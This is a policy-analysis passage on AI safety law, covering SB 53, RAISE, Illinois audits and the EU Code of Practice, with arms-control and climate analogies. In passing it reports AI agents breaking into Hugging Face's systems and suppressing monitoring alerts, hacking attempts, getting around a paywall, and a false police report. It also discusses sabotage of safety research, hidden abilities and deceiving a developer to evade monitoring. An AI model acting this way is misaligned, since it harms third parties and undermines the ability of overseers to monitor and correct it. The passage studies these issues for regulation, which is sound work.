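The promises OpenAI made to the two states do not bind its competitors. Google and Meta are not controlled by a charity, so they need no comparable consent from an attorney general. The states were able to obtain promises from OpenAI because its founders had started it as a nonprofit years earlier. If they had set up an ordinary company, it could have raised the same money in 2025 without asking either state.

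The timing of the agreements also determined what they covered. Both attorneys general negotiated before OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone, when the obvious worry was that investors would take over a charity. They got good terms on that issue. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. After the attack, the attorneys general could not renegotiate merely because they had learned what else to ask for, whereas a regulator with power to make rules could at least have started drafting a new rule.

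Bonta promised in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that "safety will be prioritized" under the deal. Whether that happens depends partly on his office. EyesOnOpenAI believes that evidence from Musk's trial suggests OpenAI withheld important facts during the review, which could undo the condition on which Bonta agreed not to object. But the coalition isn't a party to the memorandum, so it could only write to ask him to revisit the deal. Attorneys general in both states are elected, and a successor might have other priorities. California's attorney general and OpenAI could also agree in writing to end the memorandum. Bonta seems to want something more durable, since in September 2026 he and a bipartisan group of attorneys general urged Congress to regulate large AI models and their developers.

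The nonprofit's control could also lapse without any breach. It lasts only while the nonprofit keeps a special class of shares, and under the memorandum the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up. Most of that board's members also sit on the board of the business. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. The clause that gives California's attorney general 21 days' notice and a chance to go to court would apply to that sale only if it changes who controls the business or weakens the special shares.

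## Laws that hold developers to their own safety plans

A developer can drop a voluntary safety framework whenever it likes, and deception law cannot make it publish one. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at both problems. These laws legally bind the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let each developer decide most of its contents.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting California's law into practice, bases the case for such a law on the fact that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong policy, while waiting for better evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose evidence that later rules can draw on. Several contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that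 receives developers' incident reports, so they probably have some sympathy for the approach.

### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

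Only large developers have to write a framework. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors and has little revenue.

In the framework, the developer must describe how it "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The statute doesn't specify the thresholds or the safeguards.

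Such laws can leave developers wide discretion, for example over outside testing before release. A developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but that approach could be to use them when it sees fit. When it launches a model, it must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could comply by truthfully reporting that it used none.

SB 53's main reporting duties differ in who owes them and who sees the result.

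| Document | Who owes it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | By the time of deployment | The public, with redactions |
| Summary of catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
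| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

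The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they are following their frameworks. In one respect, this ban is easier to use than the deception law in California's suit against OpenAI, because the state doesn't have to show that the public was likely to be deceived. But it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which could help a developer that didn't know its monitoring had failed.

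A large developer that breaks its framework, misses a required report or makes a forbidden statement faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Under the text the California Legislature enacted, only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must report incidents and avoid false statements. The attorney general might still be able to sue them under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law.

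### How the state would find out

SB 53 gives no official the power to enter a laboratory or test a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi says the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its evaluation arrangements. The text of the statute better supports the advocacy group's view, because the Office of Emergency Services receives what developers send it and may not notice when a developer sends nothing.

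Employees could fill part of the gap. A developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a dismissed employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

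"Covered employee", however, means only someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed that the company had skipped a promised test might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law could still protect her. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. This weakened the law, which depends heavily on tips.

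### Breaking a plan, or weakening it first

If a large developer promises in its framework to do two weeks of outside testing before each release, but launches a model after three days of testing, it has broken the law, even if the model is harmless and no customer ever read the framework. If the developer also claims in its transparency report that it completed the promised testing, the attorney general could allege a second violation.

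If the company changes "two weeks" to "an appropriate period" before the launch, the three-day test may be lawful. The company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the statute does not require anyone to approve the justification and sets no standard for judging it.

Because developers have 30 days to publish a change, one could revise its framework on Monday, launch a model on Tuesday and publish the revision almost a month later. The attorney general could argue that the old version remains binding until the company publishes the new one, which seems the more natural reading of a duty to publish a framework and comply with it. A short amendment could settle the point, which the text leaves open, by providing that no change takes effect before publication.

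A company can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the legal document, so SB 53 does not cover everything developers have promised about safety. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it continued to treat as voluntary. Because the two were separate, it is not clear that SB 53 had made Anthropic's pause pledge binding when the company dropped it from the policy two months later. A company may reasonably want two documents so that it can set itself higher goals than it is willing to be fined for missing.

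### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog called the Midas Project made an allegation against OpenAI that could have been the first test of the law. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" for cybersecurity risk, its first model to reach that level. The Midas Project said that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have safeguards against misalignment, such as sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

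OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk occurs together with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model.

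The concession weakens OpenAI's position, because a framework constrains a developer very little if the developer can settle its meaning in a document issued on launch day. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. It also said OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgment.

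SB 53's good-faith exception might protect OpenAI's statement that it had complied, if its reading of the framework was reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so it would not protect OpenAI from the separate charge that it failed to follow the framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework meant, and might well interpret an unclear sentence against the company that wrote it.

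No court has considered whether OpenAI complied. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a penalty or a lawsuit over the launch. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI complied, since the office may have closed the matter, still be working on it, or never have opened it.

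The fine would have been small, at most $1 million for one violation. A finding that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules would probably have hurt the company more, especially with business customers.

### Incidents that nobody has to report

The Hugging Face attack exposed a gap in SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not reach it. The definition of a "critical safety incident" largely explains why. There are four kinds:

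- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

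A catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion. Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems, but nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale.

The fourth kind is the most promising for the state. OpenAI had to report the incident if the agents that could suppress monitoring alerts did so by deceiving the company, and if this made a catastrophe materially more likely, though both conditions are open to dispute.

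Smaller incidents fall even further outside the definition. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs, who are suing five developers, list incidents in which AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. None of these seems to have injured anyone, but regulators would still want to know about them because a near miss can reveal a fault before it kills someone.

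SB 53 could apply to the attack in another way. It requires a developer's framework to cover risks from models used inside the company, including the risk that they get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised particular controls on internal use and OpenAI didn't apply them, it broke the law even if it had no incident to report. Whether OpenAI broke such a promise depends largely on how specific the promise was.

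In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Scott Wiener, the California state senator who also wrote SB 53. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the later law left out SB 1047's annual independent audits, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and its penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $50 million, fifty times SB 53's maximum. Pho reports that Wiener considers the narrower coverage a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

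From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. The incident reports themselves are exempt from the state's public records law. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, but it also means customers cannot tell whose model was involved.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025 that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December with amendments that removed the ban and brought the bill much closer to California's SB 53, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (2026). Like SB 53, the final law requires developers to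 publish frameworks and transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Some differences remain. Developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, and the penalty for a repeated violation can reach $3 million. New York is also setting up an office for frontier AI in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A dedicated office with experience of regulated companies should be more likely to notice a missing report than an attorney general who has to enforce a whole state's laws.

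The removal of the ban matters more than any of these additions. Under the version the legislature passed, a developer could have broken the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had followed its own plan. Under the final version, the state mainly has to check whether the developer did what it promised and made the required disclosures.

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July 2026. The accounting firm KPMG notes that it resembles the other two laws but also requires large frontier developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year. Illinois therefore legally requires something the Accord's signatories only promised, which partly addresses the complaint that nobody checks whether developers comply.

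An auditor who checks compliance assesses whether the developer followed its framework, but not necessarily whether the framework was good. A company with modest commitments and complete records could pass every year, while one that committed to much more and missed a single deadline would have to explain an adverse finding. Audits make it harder for a company to break its plan unnoticed, but they also give it another reason to keep the plan modest.

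### California's rules for auditors

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The laws regulate the people who audit AI companies but do not require any company to have an audit.

From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone in California from selling or conducting a covered AI audit without registering with the state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out the conditions. An auditor may not have a financial or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign to an audit anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of that audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

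These rules address several of the complaints about the Accord's auditors. But they define a "covered" audit as one that assesses controls necessary for compliance with state law, so an auditor hired only to satisfy the Accord would apparently fall outside the definition. The companies also promised to hire their Accord auditors two years before registration begins.

SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which are auditors with a state credential. Developers have no duty to use them, but under one of the two laws an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability for harm. This incentive will lead developers to hire auditors, though some may mainly want the protection. The credential's value will depend on how willing the state is to withdraw it from lenient auditors, even when their clients are satisfied.

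On 18 September Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and convened a group of experts to recommend stronger laws. The order also raises the possibility of placing verification organizations on site at frontier companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch". If the state eventually required companies to host these organizations, embedded evaluators would no longer depend on Anthropic and OpenAI granting them access voluntarily.

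### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU requires developers to control risk and offers a voluntary plan as one way to show compliance. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

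The Act doesn't specify how to meet these duties. In July 2025, independent experts completed a voluntary Code of Practice through a process organised by the European Commission. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the Code can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while others have to convince the Commission in some other way. Signing doesn't guarantee immunity, but the Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code and may take their commitments into account when setting fines.

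When the Commission published its list of signatories in August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

Meta must still comply with the Act after refusing to sign the Code, but it has given up an agreed way to do so. The Commission has also warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information. A developer in Meta's position can still argue that its own methods work just as well. If the Commission treated every departure from the Code as a breach, that argument would be of little use and the Code would in practice be mandatory.

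The safety chapter is much more demanding than SB 53. A signatory has to consider four named risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and may not put a model on the market if its risk exceeds that level. It must also have independent outside evaluators assess a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified evaluators.

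Signatories send their frameworks and a report on each model to the EU AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risks. California requires developers to publish more but gives an expert regulator less to examine. The European arrangement is better for catching technical weaknesses if the AI Office has enough good staff, but if it doesn't, outsiders are less likely to notice.

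Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can:

- demand documents and information
- evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model
- require a provider to reduce a risk
- restrict, withdraw or recall a model

Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

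The power to withdraw a model comes close to approval power, though the Commission uses it after a model has reached the market rather than licensing each release. Officials will normally start by requesting information, and may first offer the company a "structured dialogue". The Act doesn't oblige them to announce either step, so a developer can be under scrutiny for some time before the public hears of it. A company that ignores a request for information, or answers with incorrect or misleading information, can be fined for that alone.

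The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, although the Code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use. CBS News reports that one of the two models in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack had not been released. If a company never intended to sell such a model, there might be no duty under the Act for the Commission to enforce.

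### Congress and the states

Congress has not enacted an equivalent of SB 53. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill, and on the day the six companies signed the Accord, opponents blocked another bill that would have provided for review of frontier models.

Federal politicians have also tried to override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the government has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law. That is difficult when Congress has passed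 no law on the subject.

The frontier AI statutes vary less than supporters of pre-emption suggest when they argue that developers cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules for one model. That is a good argument against fifty different laws, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that RAISE harmonises with California's rules instead of adding to a patchwork. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks in the three laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has actively opposed state regulation. A developer could write one framework for all of these states and adjust its incident reports to the shortest deadline.

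The contents of a federal law would matter more than whether there is one. A statute that copied SB 53 and overrode state laws would require developers nationwide to follow their published plans, but it would also eliminate Illinois's audits and New York's shorter deadline. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes SB 53 as a national standard for a similar reason. Congress could preserve the stricter state rules by setting a minimum and letting states add to it, but developers would then get less of the uniformity they want.

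SB 53 allows developers to meet its incident-reporting requirements by following federal ones. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal version, and failing to do so violates California law. Federal agency guidance is usually non-binding, but under this clause it could become binding on a developer that chose to follow it, without a vote in Congress.

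### Whether the law rewards weak plans

Under SB 53, a company with demanding thresholds risks a penalty for missing one, even if a competitor with vague thresholds could lawfully do the same thing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, similarly said that a company must adopt a safety plan of its choice, which it can change as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. He thought this made OpenAI's alleged breach "especially embarrassing".

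Defenders reply that the plan is public and has to address the required topics. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandated transparency the right starting point. A company that weakens its framework has to publish an explanation that competitors, journalists and legislators can read. California's legislature had also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, so the law should improve the worst disclosures even if it doesn't improve the best.

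SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and exposes those that leave out any of the ten required topics. It does much less about a framework that covers every topic in cautious generalities, because the law mostly requires descriptions. Publicity may not make up for this weakness, since it did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge.

Penalties of $1 million are too low to give a developer much reason either to remove specific promises from its safety framework or to honor expensive ones. Higher penalties would strengthen both incentives, so a legislature that raised them without setting minimum safeguards could end up with frameworks that reduce developers' legal risk without making their models safer.

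The EU has the best answer to the objection, because a provider there must mitigate systemic risks regardless of what it promises in its framework. If it lowers its own standards, the Commission can still find them inadequate. This approach requires officials who can judge whether a safeguard is good enough. California avoided that need by leaving the choice of safeguards to developers. A state without such officials could at least require a notice period, like the 21 days in OpenAI's memorandum with California, to give regulators and customers time to object to a weaker framework before the company relies on it.

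## Mixed arrangements between states: arms control and climate

Governments have made mixed arrangements with one another for decades, usually to settle something that at least one of them would not put in a treaty. A government might keep a matter out of a treaty because it has no way to verify a limit, wants to keep the figures secret, needs to act faster than treaty negotiators could, or wants to avoid a vote in its legislature. The best-documented examples are the nuclear agreements of the late Cold War and the Paris Agreement on climate change.

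### The bomber outside SALT II

The second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, limited American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. The two governments could not agree whether to count the Tu-22M, a Soviet bomber that NATO called Backfire. American officials feared that it could reach the United States, especially if refuelled in the air, while the Soviet Union insisted that it was a medium-range aircraft. Croker (2012) traces the dispute from a 1974 summit in Vladivostok to the Vienna meeting. *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978), published during the talks by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, links the dispute to uncertainty about what the aircraft could do, how fast the Soviet Union was building it, and where it would be based.

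They settled the matter with a statement outside the treaty. On 16 June, two days before the signing, Brezhnev handed Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give the Backfire intercontinental range, by in-flight refuelling or any other means, and would not build it any faster. He confirmed that production would not exceed 30 aircraft a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the obligations under it.

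Carter's reply gave the assurance some of the treaty's force. If the Soviet Union broke the assurance, the United States could argue that the bargain behind the treaty had failed. The treaty, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*, let either country withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests.

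The Soviet Union declared 156 heavy bombers under SALT II. Building 30 a year, it could have added about 195 Backfires between the signing and the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985, and none would have counted towards the limits.

The assurance was also harder to verify than the treaty's main limits. Each country was to check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites and listening stations. Satellites can count missile silos and bombers on an airfield. But a bomber's range depends on its fuel, load and how it is flown, and photographs cannot show whether its owner intends to refuel it.

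SALT II never entered into force. The State Department's Office of the Historian describes a hard fight for ratification, in which 19 senators signed a letter raising serious concerns. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay considering the treaty. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, Carter then announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. As signatories, both countries still had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but its detailed limits now depended on political promises, much like the Backfire assurance.

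In March 1987 Reagan reported on Soviet compliance with both sets of promises in *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance*. He accused the Soviet Union of four violations of its political commitment to observe SALT II, including deploying a prohibited new missile and exceeding the permitted number of missile launchers and bombers. The report also found that the Soviet Union had acted inconsistently with its assurance on the Backfire by deploying the aircraft to Arctic bases, and had "evidently" built slightly more than 30 a year until 1984.

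If these findings are right, the Soviet Union complied with the side assurance at least as well as with the central limits. The production overrun was small and temporary. The Arctic bases are harder to judge, because Brezhnev had ruled out giving the aircraft intercontinental capability "in any other manner" but had not mentioned bases. American intelligence could at least estimate how many aircraft were built each year, but the promise about range was vague enough for both governments to claim they were right.

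Reagan had long opposed SALT II, so the findings need some caution. His administration accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the total of 2,504 launchers and bombers that the Soviet Union had declared in 1979. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon objected that the public report left out older missile launchers and bombers that the Soviet Union had been dismantling. Officials replied that the secret version covered these and that the total was still slightly too high. The disagreement was partly about whether some old bombers had become refuelling tankers.

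The United States had no court to hear its complaints, and according to Reagan, years of raising them diplomatically had produced no correction in any SALT II case. On 27 May 1986 he ended American observance of all the SALT limits. The United States exceeded one of the treaty's limits that November, when it deployed its 131st heavy bomber equipped with cruise missiles. Ending observance was the main sanction available, but it also released the Soviet Union from its promises.

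### Two declarations beside START I

On 31 July 1991 the two countries signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which had far more intrusive inspections. They again left out the Backfire, along with long-range nuclear cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. They addressed both subjects in written declarations that they called "politically binding".

The official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty*, explains that international law does not govern such an undertaking, so there are no rules on compliance, changes or withdrawal. A party that breaks one can expect "an appropriate political response". The commentary still treats it as a promise and says the other party has every reason to care whether it is kept.

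In the cruise missile declaration, each country promised to state every year the maximum number of long-range nuclear missiles it planned to deploy at sea in each of the next five years. It could revise the figures annually, but neither country would deploy more than 880 missiles in any year. The limit applied only to missiles on ships and submarines, so either country could keep any number in storage.

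The United States gave two reasons for keeping these missiles out of START. It did not consider them strategic weapons, and it thought nobody could verify a limit on them. Nuclear and conventional versions of the same missile can look alike, and foreign inspectors searching a navy's submarines would see much besides the missiles. The parties promised to keep looking for a method of verification, but according to the commentary, they had found none and were no longer discussing it.

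Keeping the declaration non-binding also avoided a problem with Congress. Under American law at the time, the executive could not "obligate" the country to limit its armaments except through a treaty or further legislation. The administration reasoned that a political promise created no such obligation, so it sent the declarations to the Senate only for information. A senator might have objected that a limit the Soviet Union was expected to rely on should count as an obligation.

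Secrecy also mattered. The two countries agreed to exchange unpublished lists of the types of ship and submarine that could carry the missiles, and confidential figures on shorter-range missiles (300 to 600 kilometres), which only the Soviet Union had.

The 880 limit was easy to keep because it exceeded any current or planned American inventory. Both countries also ruled out cruise missiles carrying two or more nuclear weapons, which neither had. The declaration gave each side some information about the other's plans, but it required hardly any restraint, so compliance with the limit is little evidence that political promises work.

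In the Backfire declaration, the Soviet Union again promised not to give the aircraft intercontinental range, and added a promise to have no more than 300 in its air force and 200 in its navy. It could not use spare places under one limit to exceed the other. These limits improved on the 1979 assurance because existing aircraft are easier to count than aircraft leaving a factory. The declaration was to last as long as START, which expired in 2009. But the Soviet Union collapsed within five months of the signing, and Russia's shrinking military budget probably did more than the declaration to limit its bomber fleet.

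The documents outside the main text of START differed in status. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of Declarations and Statements Associated with the Treaty* distinguishes the declarations from "agreed statements" and "joint statements". Agreed statements were part of the treaty and needed the Senate's consent, while joint statements were authoritative interpretations of the treaty but not part of it. The negotiators put each point in the category they thought appropriate and told the Senate which category that was.

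### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

Both countries soon expected their annual cruise missile figure to be zero, because their presidents had made much larger promises. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are intended for use on a battlefield or at sea. Mikhail Gorbachev responded in early October with similar measures, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. These announcements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

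Bush wanted to act quickly because hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August and the Soviet Union was breaking up with thousands of tactical nuclear weapons spread across its republics. START had taken nine years to negotiate and would not enter into force until December 1994. A treaty on tactical weapons would also have needed agreed definitions, a count of each side's warheads and a way to inspect storage sites.

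| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery shells and warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles | Bring home from abroad and destroy | Destroy, together with nuclear land mines |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Remove from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Remove from ships and submarines; destroy a third |
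| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Destroy half |
| Tactical bombs and missiles carried by aircraft | Keep some in Europe | Destroy half |

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives resemble unilateral assurances, except that Bush publicly asked Moscow to respond, though he did not make the American withdrawals depend on its answer. The announcements did not provide for inspections or include agreed starting figures. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92*, present the initiatives as a model for times when formal arms control has stalled, because a president can take such steps without legislative approval. They credit the initiatives with deep reductions in tactical weapons.

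The Soviet successor states had moved all their tactical nuclear weapons to Russia by mid-1992, and the US Navy finished removing its own from ships that summer. The American ground-launched weapons numbered about 2,150 warheads, and the United States dismantled the last of its nuclear artillery shells in 2003. Russia told other governments in 2010 that it had cut its tactical arsenal to no more than a quarter of the 1991 Soviet level.

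Nobody outside Russia can reliably convert that fraction into a number of warheads, because estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 range from about 12,000 to nearly 22,000. A quarter could be anywhere from about 3,000 to 5,500. An agreed count at the start would have made Russia's claim much more informative, even without inspectors.

American officials began to voice doubts publicly in 2004, when one said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments on ground-based weapons. Russia's foreign ministry replied that Russia had acted out of goodwill, not obligation. This was legally correct, but it did little to answer whether Russia had done what Yeltsin announced.

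Later American assessments are hard to reconcile. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department's 2020 compliance report found Russia was not keeping all its pledges and no longer felt bound by its pledge to eliminate and stop producing nuclear warheads for its ground forces. The newspaper confused the initiatives with an agreement on peaceful nuclear technology, so its summary should be read with some care. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported that a later edition, apparently from 2022, found Russia in compliance. Russia may have changed its behaviour, or American officials may have changed how they read the pledges, but outsiders cannot tell which because there are no inspections.

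The official reports may also be covering the subject less. The U.S. State Department (2023) gave the initiatives their own section, between those on the New START treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The table of contents of the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) lists no section between the ones on those two treaties.

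The initiatives worked best where each government wanted to make the cuts anyway. Moscow wanted its weapons out of the republics before it lost control of them. Washington had little use for nuclear artillery in a reunified Germany, where the shells would have landed on friendly territory. Once those motives weakened, little else held the governments to their promises. Russia's conventional forces declined in the 1990s, which made its remaining tactical weapons more valuable to it.

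The United States has also reconsidered its 1991 promise. In 2018 it announced plans for a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, and Congress later required the Navy to develop one. Putting it on attack submarines would reverse part of Bush's withdrawal, but the government would not have to leave a treaty or notify anyone. Bush made the promise alone because that was quick, and a successor can also act alone to drop it quickly.

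### What the Paris Agreement requires

Climate negotiators tried binding targets before voluntary ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most industrialized countries accepted legally binding limits on their emissions, and a country that missed its limit was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 that summer against joining any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries from new commitments in the same period, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada ratified it but withdrew in 2011, when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin, and avoided the penalty because it applied only to countries that stayed.

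The Paris Agreement of 2015 is a treaty whose procedural duties bind its parties. Each party must prepare a national climate plan, known as a nationally determined contribution, submit a new one every five years, and report on its emissions and progress. It must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its plan. But each party chooses its own target, and the treaty does not oblige it to reach it. A government that submits on time meets the procedural duty even if its target is weak, and an ambitious target does not excuse a late submission.

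A dispute over one verb nearly held up the final agreement. The last draft provided that developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. American negotiators objected because a binding duty of that kind would probably have needed the Senate's consent. The conference changed the word to "should", as a technical correction, before adopting the text. President Obama then joined the agreement on his own authority.

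Keeping the Paris Agreement's targets non-binding allowed nearly every country to join, including China and India, which had no emissions limits under Kyoto. But Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2020, Joe Biden rejoined in 2021, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Since the treaty could not have forced the United States to meet its target, these withdrawals had more to do with domestic politics than with legal risk. A president can join or leave such an agreement without the Senate, so a new president can reverse a predecessor's decision.

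### Review and the compliance committee

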